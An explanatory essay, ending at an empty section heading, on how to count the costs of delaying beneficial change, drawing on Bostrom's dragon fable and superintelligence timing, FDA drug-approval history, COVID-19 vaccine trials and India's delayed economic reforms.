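# The costs of slowing beneficial change, and how gradualists answer them

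## What delay costs and how it is counted

Gradualism is the view that major changes to human life should come in steps, slowly enough for people to judge each one before the next. It is an old position in politics, and its defenders now also apply it to medicine, economic reform and new technologies, including artificial intelligence. The standing objection is that if a change would do good, people go without its benefits each year it is delayed. Some die whom a cure would have saved, and families stay poor. This loss is the cost of delay. Gradualists can accept that it exists, and the dispute is over how large it is and what is gained by waiting.

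### The Dragon-Tyrant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the objection as a fairy tale in *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2002), which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* reprinted in 2005. A dragon, which stands for ageing, demands ten thousand people every evening. As it grows, the tribute rises to eighty thousand a day and then to a hundred thousand. The kingdom always sends its old people. The king builds a railway to carry them, and administering the tribute takes up a seventh of the economy.

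Engineers then find a composite material that can pierce the dragon's scales. They petition the king for money, but he is away fighting a tiger that has killed one farmer, and the petition gets lost. He holds a public hearing only after the engineers have travelled the country making their case. At the hearing, his adviser on morality argues that it is a blessing that life is finite, and a small boy says that he wants his granny back.

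The missile takes twelve years to build. On the night of the launch, the boy from earlier in the story, now a young clerk, begs the king to stop the last train to the mountain because his father is on it. The king refuses for fear of disturbing the dragon. The missile hits, and while the crowd cheers, the king asks why they started so late, when they could have killed the dragon five or perhaps ten years sooner. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, a five-year delay kills about 183 million people.

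The daily figure is based on fact. In the moral that follows the story, Bostrom estimated that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, or roughly 100,000 a day and 37 million a year. He wrote that if the cure came in 25 years instead of 24, the extra deaths would outnumber Canada's population.

The story also shows that haste has risks. The chief engineer tells the hearing that she cannot guarantee success, and a stray test missile hits a hospital and kills several hundred people. A week before the planned launch, she reports that everything is ready. Firing at once instead of waiting the week would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. The king sends her away to check everything again. Four years of tribute is about 146 million people, so the extra week is expected to save more lives than it loses if the checks cut the chance of a miss by at least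 half a percentage point. Waiting is a reasonable bet, and a gradualist would have made it too.

Bostrom assumes in the story that the remedy eventually works and that haste adds only a limited danger, since a failed shot would lose time and some lives but could not destroy the kingdom. He also has the deaths stop on the evening the dragon falls, and few real remedies could work that quickly. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the calculated harm from delay, sometimes by a great deal.

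### What gradualists want the time for

At the king's hearing, the adviser on morality objects to killing the dragon at all, and nobody asks for a slower or more careful attack. So the fable is a good answer to people who think ageing should be left alone, but a weaker one to gradualists, who can accept the goal and still worry about making an irreversible mistake in pursuing it.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, gave the political version of that worry in the 1940s. William Gorton's *Karl Popper*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Popper favored "piecemeal social engineering" over the utopian kind, which remodels a whole society from a blueprint. The piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, watches the effects and adjusts. Popper argued that a society is too complicated for anyone to foresee what a large change will do. When many institutions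 change at once, nobody can tell afterwards which change caused which effect, so the reformer has no way to find out that he was wrong.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has applied a similar idea to individual minds. In *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for people who imagine better worlds, he writes that people should not grow smarter faster than they can integrate their new intelligence. He also prefers small changes to the mind over big ones, because he thinks anyone who designs a big change is going beyond what they can imagine.

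Popper asked for small steps, which need not be slow. If the effects of a step show within weeks, the next can follow within weeks, and the delay does little harm. Delay does the most harm when the effects take years to appear. Popper also held that human misery is the most urgent problem of public policy, and that nobody may treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. He was arguing against utopian planners, but his argument is also a problem for gradualists when the people who wait are dying now and most of the people whom caution protects are not yet born.

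The short forum post *arguments for and against gradual change* says that gradual change suits matters that are uncertain or heavily disputed, but can do harm where the need is urgent and the outcome fairly sure. Many cases are both urgent and uncertain, and judging them requires at least a rough estimate of how much harm delay would do and how much it would prevent.

### Four kinds of loss

Deaths are the simplest loss to count. Researchers can use mortality figures to estimate how many deaths the benefit would have prevented if it had arrived earlier. Survivors can also lose income, schooling and choice to poverty, which economists measure in money or in years spent below a poverty line. Because poverty also kills, adding the two losses without adjusting for the overlap counts some people twice.

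Delay also wastes cosmic resources. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so a civilisation that reaches them later finds less left. Bostrom calls the value lost this way "astronomical waste". Nearly all of it lies in lives that never begin, so it matters mainly to people who regard that as a loss.

The remaining cost is exposure to a danger that the change would have ended. This cost is easy to leave out because it is a probability. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) raises it against those who want to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom grants that superintelligence would bring grave risks, but argues that going without it is not safe either, because 170,000 people die every day (the figure is higher here because he now counts deaths from all causes) and other powerful technologies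 seem likely to raise the risk to the whole species. If such dangers had, for illustration, one chance in a thousand of ending humanity each year, a ten-year delay in removing them would add about one chance in a hundred that humanity ends.

### The basic sum

If a delay of *d* years postpones a benefit of *b* a year, then

loss = *b* × *d*.

A hypothetical cure would save 100,000 lives a year once everyone who needs it has it. If they could all get it immediately, a two-year delay would lead to 200,000 deaths that the cure would have prevented.

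The formula holds even when benefits spread slowly, as most do. If the yearly benefit rises from zero and levels off at *b*, a delay shifts the whole curve *d* years later. Once both the original and delayed curves have levelled off, the delayed programme's total benefit is smaller by *d* years at the full level, regardless of how the benefit rose. Slow diffusion therefore reduces the loss from delay only when part of the curve does not shift.

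Suppose that the cure spreads at an even pace over ten years, so that it saves 50,000 lives a year at the halfway point and 100,000 a year from year ten. If a delay pushes both the start and the finish back two years, the loss is the same 200,000 lives. But the rollout may still finish in year ten if its real limit is training nurses and building cold stores, and that work continues during the delay. The rollout then runs from year two to year ten, and the loss falls to 100,000 lives.

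| How the cure spreads | Lives saved by the end of year 12, no delay | The same, start two years late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Over ten years; the finish slips too | 700,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Over ten years; the finish stays at year 10 | 700,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Over ten years; the finish moves up to year 8 | 700,000 | 700,000 | 0 |

For an even rollout, the loss equals *b* times the number of years by which the halfway point slips. The bottom row shows the gradualist's best case, in which the two years of delay are used for trials that win over doctors and patients, and adoption then takes six years instead of ten. Whether real delays ever work like this is an empirical question, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think it likely.

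Partial substitutes reduce the loss by lowering *b*. If an older drug already saves 40,000 of the 100,000, a two-year delay means 120,000 lives lost. The chance that the cure would have failed matters more, and people forget it more easily. If there is no older drug and the cure has a one in four chance of working, the expected loss is 50,000 lives, and lower still if a bad drug would do harm before doctors withdrew it. Anyone who calculates the loss afterwards from the remedies that turned out to work is assuming that their success was certain.

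Compounding increases the loss. Suppose a reform would raise a country's growth from 2 to 5 per cent a year, and the government delays it for ten years. In every later year, for as long as the fast growth lasts, income is about a quarter lower than it would have been without the delay, because growth starts from a smaller base. The yearly shortfall grows with the economy, so a fixed *b* cannot describe it.

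Delay can also make a benefit arrive too late. If builders finish a sea wall one month after a great flood, the delay has lost far more than one month of the wall's average benefit. A treatment that arrives after a patient's death cannot help that patient. Likewise, the missile would have done nothing for the clerk's father, whose train was due at the mountain five minutes before the launch.

### Whose lives count, and when

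The basic calculation treats delay as only postponing a benefit. That fails for an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, because nobody gets a second try. In the fable, a miss would set the kingdom back four years, and the king's week of checking looks sensible. If a miss had meant the end of the kingdom, he might well have checked for much longer.

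The invented cure can show how much longer. Suppose the technology behind it has a small chance of killing everyone, and two years of testing would lower that chance. Testing for that long would still lead to 200,000 deaths. If every death counts equally, how much must the testing lower the chance to be worth those deaths?

Whether the testing is worth the delay depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, and creating extra people has no weight. The loss from extinction is then, in round numbers, the eight billion people now alive, and the testing is worth the delay if it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 40,000. On an impersonal view, lives that will exist only if people now act in a certain way also matter. If humanity would otherwise have a hundred million births a year for ten thousand years, extinction would prevent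 a trillion lives, and the testing is worth the delay if it cuts the risk by as little as 1 in 5 million. On these numbers, almost anyone who takes the impersonal view and thinks that testing helps at all will be a gradualist.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) uses a person-affecting view, which Bostrom acknowledges is partial. In the preface to the forum version, he explains that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it out because of length, and that judging the best timeline all things considered would require including other factors.

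The two views agree again if the new technology would also end a danger. Suppose it would remove the yearly one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction assumed earlier. Two years of testing would then leave humanity exposed for two more years, adding about 1 in 500 to the risk of extinction, so the testing would have to cut the technology's own extinction risk by slightly more than 1 in 500 to be worth doing. That threshold is nearly the same whether extinction would mean losing eight billion lives or a trillion, because testing and skipping the tests both carry a risk of extinction.

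Time discounting changes the answer again. Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it comes, usually by a fixed percentage a year. Some reasons for this are practical, such as the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. Bostrom models that chance separately, so he considers only pure time preference, which is caring less about what happens later simply because it is later. At 3 per cent a year, a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a life today, and a life five centuries from now for less than a millionth. The trillion future people in the example count as about 3.3 billion. The impersonal threshold rises from 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 60,000, most of the way back to the person-affecting figure. Many philosophers think discounting lives this way is indefensible, since a death in the year 2500 is no less bad for the person who dies.

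In that example, discounting weakens the case for waiting. In Bostrom's own model, where the prize is centuries of extra life for people already alive, discounting usually strengthens it. The extra centuries are far off, so discounting shrinks their value, but it barely reduces the weight of dying in a botched launch, because that risk is near. A higher discount rate therefore makes the best launch date later. The effect can reverse again if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, as well as longer. Impatience then favors reaching the better life sooner, which makes the best launch date earlier.

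## Medicines and vaccines held back for testing

Governments make companies test a medicine before they can sell it, so medicines that work reach patients later than they otherwise might. Economists and doctors have been estimating the losses from that delay since the early 1970s, so drug approval has been studied for longer than most other cases of caution.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

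Thalidomide was a sedative that companies began selling in Europe in the late 1950s. Thousands of women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with missing or deformed limbs. There were few such births in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), blocked the drug's sale on the grounds that the company seeking approval had not tested it adequately.

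Some Americans took thalidomide anyway. A 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, but put almost no limits on giving it to patients experimentally. According to Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients received the drug, including 624 women whom doctors reported as pregnant, and ten babies were born deformed as a result. The doctors had no legal duty to tell anyone that the drug was experimental.

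Congress amended the law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA no longer had a deadline for its decision, and it could change or stop tests on people. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 about expensive new drugs of doubtful value. As the economist Sam Peltzman pointed out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the old law had been enough to keep thalidomide off the market, but Congress would probably not have passed the new one without the scandal.

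The burden on companies was already growing, and it grew much faster afterwards. Seidman gives the example of the drug firm Parke-Davis, which submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and more than 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Peltzman's estimate

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman wanted to know how much of the fall the amendments had caused, and whether patients were better or worse off as a result.

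Peltzman first built a model of drug introductions from the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs each year from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

The loss of 25 drugs a year matters only if some of them would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug would have dropped once doctors had some experience with it. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 had the same share of prescriptions four years after launch as one year after, at only slightly lower prices. He concluded that doctors had wasted very little money on bad drugs.

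He then estimated the consumer surplus from new drugs, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. A year's new drugs produced a surplus of about $52 million a year before the amendments and $10 million after. Since a drug stays useful for years, he treated the $42 million difference as a permanent loss and discounted it at 10 per cent, which gives $420 million for each year's missing drugs. After further adjustments, he put the loss from reduced innovation at $300–400 million a year, plus about $50 million because old drugs faced less price competition. Allowing for some savings on ineffective drugs, the net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion that Americans then spent on medicines each year.

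Peltzman also checked his results against expert judgement. If specialists could spot bad drugs sooner than ordinary doctors, hospitals should have avoided the drugs that other buyers later gave up. Hospitals did buy fewer new drugs at first, but within four years they were buying the pre-1962 drugs almost as heavily as everyone else. Evaluations by the American Medical Association supported the amendments more. On a deliberately harsh reading, 8 of the 80 drugs it had assessed from 1960–62 were ineffective, against 2 of 94 from 1964–70. Even so, the money saved was much less than the estimated loss.

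Peltzman's estimate depends on doctors judging drugs well. In hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson told him that doctors often prescribed drugs that experts thought they should hardly use at all. If so, steady sales show only that doctors kept making the same mistake. Peltzman acknowledged that the method also suits ordinary drugs better than extraordinary ones. It does not estimate deaths, and he analysed safety separately, comparing the harm from occasional disasters like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major advances. He still thought the law went too far, but Seidman called that part of the analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

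Peltzman's model also could not separate the effects of the amendments from those of other changes around 1962. Chemists might have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide might have frightened companies and doctors even if Congress had done nothing. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), compared the United States with Britain, which had not tightened its rules as much. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, so a good part of the American decline probably had causes other than the amendments.

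Grabowski and colleagues still estimated that the amendments had made each new American drug 2.3 times as expensive to develop. They thought this estimate was, if anything, too low, because British firms also had to meet American rules when they developed drugs for the American market.

### Beta-blockers and the drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared which medicines came into use in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He found that Americans got fewer new drugs and got them later, which critics of the FDA called the drug lag. British doctors told him that the drugs Americans lacked were important, while most American doctors had not heard of them. He wanted to keep regulation but release drugs earlier and monitor patients more closely afterwards.

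Much of the dispute was about beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. American doctors could prescribe one, propranolol. British doctors also had practolol and oxprenolol, which could be given to some people with asthma or heart failure who could not safely take propranolol. At the 1973 hearings, an FDA official denied that Americans were missing any valuable drug that was "known to be safe and effective". Seidman observed that this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA did not count a drug as known to be safe and effective until the evidence met its own standard.

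Some of the lag came from how the FDA handled applications rather than from testing. FDA staff told Seidman that the agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and that one official who distrusted drug companies had the power to block them. The FDA then changed its procedures, and by 1974 Wardell testified that it had improved markedly. Gradualists have no reason to defend that kind of delay, since nobody learns anything from leaving an application waiting.

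By the mid-1970s, British doctors had linked practolol to severe eye damage and scarring inside the abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets from general use. Americans avoided that harm because of the lag. But other beta-blockers proved more valuable than anyone had shown when the argument began. In 1981, the Norwegian Multicenter Study Group published a trial of timolol in 1,884 people who had survived a heart attack. Of the 939 patients on a placebo, 152 died, against 98 of the 945 on timolol, or about six fewer deaths for every hundred people treated.

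At that rate, a one-year delay in treating 100,000 such patients would mean nearly 6,000 more deaths. It would be unfair to blame the regulators of 1971 for all of those deaths, because it took a large trial to show that the drug prevented such deaths. Still, some heart patients would have benefited by chance if their doctors had been free to prescribe more of these drugs for other conditions.

### The two errors

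A regulator can approve a harmful or useless drug, or withhold one that works. Statisticians call approving a useless drug a Type I error and rejecting a good one a Type II error. More testing reduces the chance of both, but patients who need a good drug go without it during the testing. For a given amount of testing, a regulator who demands stronger evidence makes fewer Type I errors and more Type II errors.

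The victims of a bad approval are often easy to find, as when the mother of a child injured by thalidomide remembers the tablets, but the victims of a bad refusal are much harder to identify, even in principle. In the Norwegian trial, about sixteen of every hundred patients on placebo died, compared with about ten of every hundred on timolol. The drug therefore saved about six patients in every hundred, but nobody can say which six, and if it had been unavailable, nobody could have said which of the sixteen dead it would have saved. When a company abandons a drug before testing it, the treatment that patients are missing may not even have a name.

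FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, uses the term "invisible graveyard" for people who die because a drug that would have saved them is not available. It argues that the FDA is too cautious because newspapers report deaths from bad drugs but not these deaths. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the 1970s, similarly complained that Congress had held more hearings on bad approvals than his staff could count, but none that they could find on a failure to approve a drug.

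Companies push the other way by lobbying for their products, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that industry pressure on the FDA was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups. We can't tell from the incentives alone whether the agency ends up too strict or too lax, so we have to compare the harm from each kind of error.

### How strict should a trial be?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, made that comparison disease by disease. In a normal trial, a useless drug can look good because the patients who took it happened to do well. The usual standard of evidence allows a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The three researchers looked for the threshold that would do patients the least harm on average. In simplified form, they minimised

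expected harm = P(useless) × P(approve if useless) × harm of approving + P(works) × P(reject if it works) × harm of rejecting.

They used American data on the burden of each disease to weigh the two harms. Pancreatic cancer kills most patients quickly, and they assumed it had no existing therapy. The best threshold for it was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, roughly ten times as lenient as the standard one. The working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had put it at 27.9 per cent. Prostate cancer usually progresses more slowly, so patients have more to lose from a bad drug and less to lose by waiting. The best threshold for it was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard is too lenient for that disease.

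A laxer threshold also saves time. By the standard formula for trial size, a trial with a 27.8 per cent threshold needs only about a third as many patients as one with a 2.5 per cent threshold to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works. If recruiting patients is the slowest step, the trial could finish much sooner. The stricter threshold for prostate cancer would require up to a fifth more patients.

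The figures depend on how people weigh the two harms, and a dying patient may weigh them differently from an official. They also rest on the assumption that the drugs entering trials stay the same, but companies might test more useless drugs if those had a one in four chance of approval. The main result, that a single standard for every disease will be too strict for some patients and too lax for others, does not depend on the exact figures.

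The FDA already applies its standard flexibly. One of its lawyers told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. In 2006, the agency approved thalidomide for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. The agency's guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with prior evidence, is more conventional. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, criticises the guidance because its first approach is to calibrate the trial to its Type I error rate.

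### The COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised it on 18 December, just over eleven months later. Designing the vaccine took days, and testing and manufacturing took nearly all the remaining time. This is one reason to expect trials to limit how quickly cures that AI helps design reach patients.

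Eleven months was still very fast. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They risked money to save time, with little extra danger to the volunteers in the trials.

Moderna gave about 30,000 volunteers either its vaccine or a placebo. It counted 185 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, a reduction of 94 per cent. Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine Britain authorised on 2 December, counted 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group in a trial of about 43,000 people. These results established that both vaccines prevented illness for at least a couple of months and had no common, serious side effects in that time, but not how long protection lasted or how well the vaccines stopped transmission. The trials were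 also too small to detect very rare harms. If a side effect affects one person in 50,000, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 people will probably include no cases of it.

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They fitted a model to each country's deaths, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, and 19.8 million based on excess deaths, which include many that were not officially reported. On the excess-deaths measure, they estimated that 31.4 million deaths would have occurred without vaccines.

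Some months of vaccination saved more lives than others, so a vaccine one month earlier would not necessarily have saved a twelfth of that total, or 1.65 million lives. Few people had any protection in the first weeks, and the value of later months depended on when each country had its wave of infections. *Anatomy of the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination campaign in Italy* estimates that vaccination averted 29,350 deaths in Italy by early July 2021, or about 5 per 10,000 people. Watson and colleagues put the average for high-income countries over the full year at 66 per 10,000. The two models differ, but the first half of the year is unlikely to have brought half of the benefit.

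The answer also depends on what else would have happened a month earlier. If factories, deliveries and clinics had all run a month ahead, coverage at every point in 2021 would have been what it actually became a month later. Without vaccines, about 2.6 million people a month would have died on average. If the danger had been constant and vaccines were preventing 80 per cent of deaths by the end of the year, the earlier rollout would have saved as many additional lives over the whole year as vaccines saved in one month at that final rate. That is about 2.1 million lives, more than the simple division gives.

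Suppose instead that regulators had authorised the vaccines a month earlier but factories had made no more doses. Only people who could get doses already in storage would have gained. Say this protected 20 million people in their eighties a month sooner. If 2 per cent of them would otherwise have been infected that month, 8 per cent of those infected would have died, and the vaccine prevented 70 per cent of those deaths, earlier authorisation would have saved about 22,000 lives. These inputs are illustrative, but the two estimates differ a hundredfold, so the benefit of earlier authorisation depends heavily on supply.

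The 19.8 million figure depends on what people would have done without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread. But many rich countries lifted restrictions because their people had been vaccinated, and without vaccines they might have kept the restrictions. In that case, fewer people would have died than the model predicts, and part of the vaccines' benefit would have been an end to lockdowns. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study of drug regulation, argues that faster approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for the economy as well as health.

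People also died because vaccines were distributed slowly, a delay that testing did not cause. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have averted another 599,300 deaths if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its people by the end of 2021. In low-income countries, that would have more than doubled the number of lives saved.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

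Some researchers thought testing could have been even faster. In an ordinary trial, volunteers go about their lives, and researchers wait for enough of them to catch the disease. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (2020), Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed giving young, healthy volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then exposing them to the virus. Such a trial might need only a few hundred people, and researchers would not have to wait for them to catch the virus on their own.

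The danger to volunteers was small next to the possible benefit. People in their mid-twenties had around a one in ten thousand chance of dying if infected, so infecting 200 of them would cause an expected 0.02 deaths. Even the low estimate of 22,000 lives saved by getting a vaccine a month sooner is about a million times larger. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who fell seriously ill and knew little about the long-term effects. A death might also have damaged public trust in the vaccine.

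Challenge trials had practical limits too. A vaccine that protects 25-year-olds may not protect 80-year-olds, who were most at risk. Researchers would still have needed to vaccinate thousands of people and follow them for side effects, and the FDA wanted about two months of such data. Researchers also had to produce a suitable virus and find a safe dose, and in Britain they did not infect their first volunteer until March 2021. They exposed 36 young adults, about half of whom became infected, and none became seriously ill.

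Pfizer's large trial took only 15 weeks from its first injections to its first results, because the virus was spreading widely. A challenge trial could have saved at most part of that time, and only if regulators had accepted less safety data or collected it in parallel. The case for challenge trials is stronger when an infection is rare, because an ordinary trial may then take years.

### Letting the sickest go first

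Gradualists can answer much of the criticism by supporting gradual approval, in which some patients can get a drug while researchers are still testing it. Under expanded access, seriously ill patients with no good alternative can take an experimental drug outside a trial. Emergency use authorisation, which the FDA used for the COVID-19 vaccines, allows wider use in a crisis. Accelerated approval, which the agency introduced in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then show that patients live longer or better.

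This follows the reasoning of Isakov and colleagues. People with a deadly disease lose the most by waiting and have the least to fear from a bad drug, so they get new drugs first, and everyone else learns from what happens to them. The policy works only if someone finds out the results and acts on them.

The record for cancer drugs is mixed. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 had been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives, 19 had not, and it was still unclear for 7. The FDA had given regular approval to 29 of the 46, so at least nine had it without that proof.

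Failures on this scale do not by themselves show that early approval is a mistake. If one in four drugs works, and a trial detects 90 per cent of those but also passes 27.8 per cent of the useless ones, as the pancreatic cancer calculation would allow, nearly half of the approved drugs would be useless. The policy could still be the best one for dying patients. Accelerated approval relaxes the requirements for what a trial measures more than it relaxes the statistical threshold, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But anyone who gives the sickest patients access first should expect many of the drugs to fail.

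The harm grows when failed drugs stay on sale. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The blood-cancer drug Pepaxto received accelerated approval in February 2021, and within months a trial suggested that patients on it were dying sooner than those on an existing drug. The FDA did not formally withdraw its approval until 2024. In 2022, Congress tried to shorten such delays by letting the FDA require that a follow-up trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

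Giving patients early access to a treatment can also make it harder to learn whether the treatment works. In 2020, an American expanded access programme enrolled more than 100,000 COVID-19 patients to receive blood plasma from people who had recovered. It had no comparison group, so doctors could not tell whether the plasma was saving lives. The British RECOVERY trial randomly assigned more than 11,000 patients to plasma or ordinary care, and in 2021 reported that 24 per cent of each group had died within 28 days. In 2020, the same trial had taken about three months to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among the sickest patients. American hospitals could have allocated plasma by lottery while it was scarce, and the results from the first patients would then have helped to determine whether others should receive it.

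## India's late economic reforms and the delay of Golden Rice

For three decades after independence in 1947, India's governments restricted foreign trade, decided what private firms could make and ran much of heavy industry themselves. They began to loosen these controls in the early 1980s and went much further in 1991. Growth picked up, and poverty and child deaths fell. To estimate how much better off poor Indians would have been if the reforms had come sooner, economists have to construct a hypothetical history, because a whole country has no control group.

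### Aiyar's estimate

Swaminathan Aiyar, a former editor of India's two largest financial newspapers, estimated in *Socialism Kills* (2009) that reforming India's economy ten years earlier would have saved 14.5 million children, made 261 million more people literate and lifted 109 million more out of poverty. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the paper.

He built his alternative history by moving each decade's growth ten years earlier. Econlib (2009), an economics website that praised the paper, quotes the growth rates he used.

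| Decade | Actual growth in income per person, % a year | Growth in Aiyar's scenario, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | about 1.5 (the average since independence) | 2.89 |
| 1980s | 2.89 | 4.19 |
| 1990s | 4.19 | 6.78 |
| 2000s | 6.78 | 6.78 |

On these rates, the average Indian would have been about two-thirds richer by 2001 and would have stayed that far ahead.

*Delayed economic reform killed 14.5 million children*, a column on Aiyar's website Swaminomics, explains how he estimated the effect of higher income on people's lives. He calculated how fast infant mortality, illiteracy and poverty had changed relative to GDP since 1971, and assumed the same relationship would have held if India had grown faster. In 2008, 54 of every thousand Indian babies died before their first birthday, compared with 27 in his faster-growth scenario. The 14.5 million figure is the total of the additional infant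 deaths over nearly four decades, while the literacy and poverty figures count people in 2008 alone.

The literacy figure is the least believable because it requires almost every Indian to have been able to read by 2008. Someone aged 50 that year was already 13 in 1971, when the imagined reforms begin, so faster growth would have come too late to get that person into primary school.

The growth rates are open to doubt as well. Readers of Econlib's post objected that oil prices, politics and foreign aid also changed between the 1970s and the 1980s. India's growth after 2000 came partly from a worldwide boom and from cheap telecommunications, which let Indian firms sell software and office work abroad. Reforms in 1971 would not have brought the boom or cheap telecommunications forward to the 1990s. Aiyar expected such criticism and wrote that he would shrug if a better model showed that Indian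 socialism had killed 10 million children.

His imagined India also goes through the same accelerations as the real one, at the same intervals, but starts sooner. The estimate is therefore evidence against starting late, but not against reforming in steps. Russia, which freed most prices at once in 1992, is the usual example of the dangers of reforming too fast. Life expectancy for Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, although researchers disagree about how much of the fall was due to the reforms and how much to drinking. Gradualists are more open to criticism about when to begin. By 1971, South Korea and Taiwan had been growing fast on exports for years, but India's planners did not act on that evidence.

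### How closely child deaths follow income

People in richer countries are healthier. Dimble and Menon (2017), in a policy brief on health in India, describe the correlation between income and life expectancy as extremely strong once a few African countries with high rates of HIV are left out. But medicine improved over the same decades that incomes rose, so an estimate of income's effect based on a simple correlation would also include the effect of better medicine.

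In *Childhood Mortality and Economic Growth* (2006), Sonia Bhalotra, an economist then at the University of Bristol, tried to separate the two. She used a national survey in which mothers reported every birth and every child's death. Her sample had 163,907 children in India's 15 largest states, born over nearly three decades. She compared states with one another over time, which let her remove the effects of anything that affected all of India in a given year, such as a new vaccine, and anything permanent about a state, such as its climate.

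Bhalotra estimated the elasticity of mortality with respect to income, meaning the percentage by which deaths of children under five change when income per person rises by 1 per cent. Without any controls, it was −0.71. With controls it was about −0.6, which implies about 6 per cent fewer child deaths when a state's income per person rises by 10 per cent. This is a large effect, but it varied a great deal between states, and in 7 of the 15 she found no statistically significant effect.

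Aiyar's figures imply a much stronger link between income and infant mortality than Bhalotra found. For two-thirds more income to halve infant mortality, the elasticity has to be about −1.4. With Bhalotra's −0.6, the rate in 2008 would have been about 40 per thousand instead of 27. She also found that growth did less for children after 1981, with the elasticity falling from −0.82 to −0.44. With the later figure, the rate would have been about 43. If the gap in every other year shrank in the same proportion, Aiyar's 14.5 million deaths would become roughly 6 to 7.5 million. This correction is crude because Bhalotra measured deaths before the age of five and Aiyar measured deaths before the age of one. Even the lower estimate is millions of children's deaths, so the correction does little to help the gradualists' case.

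A reader of Aiyar's column had made the same criticism without the econometrics, objecting that he applied the same rate of change to the periods before and after reform. The link between income and child mortality could have weakened even if the reforms were not bad for the poor. As child mortality falls, newborns make up a larger share of the remaining deaths, and Bhalotra notes that newborn deaths depend less on income.

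The evidence for Aiyar's poverty figure is better. Bhalla, in *Democracy, Growth and Development, 1951-2012*, found that growth explained most of the fall in Indian poverty and that changes in inequality explained at most a tenth of it. But lower poverty did not reliably mean fewer deaths. In *Poverty and Survival*, Bhalotra found that the link between a state's poverty rate and its infant mortality disappeared once she controlled for other trends. Agarwal and Whalley (2013), in *The 1991 Reforms, Indian Economic Growth, and Social Progress*, likewise found that social indicators usually respond weakly to income in Asia, especially in India.

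### What poorer places managed

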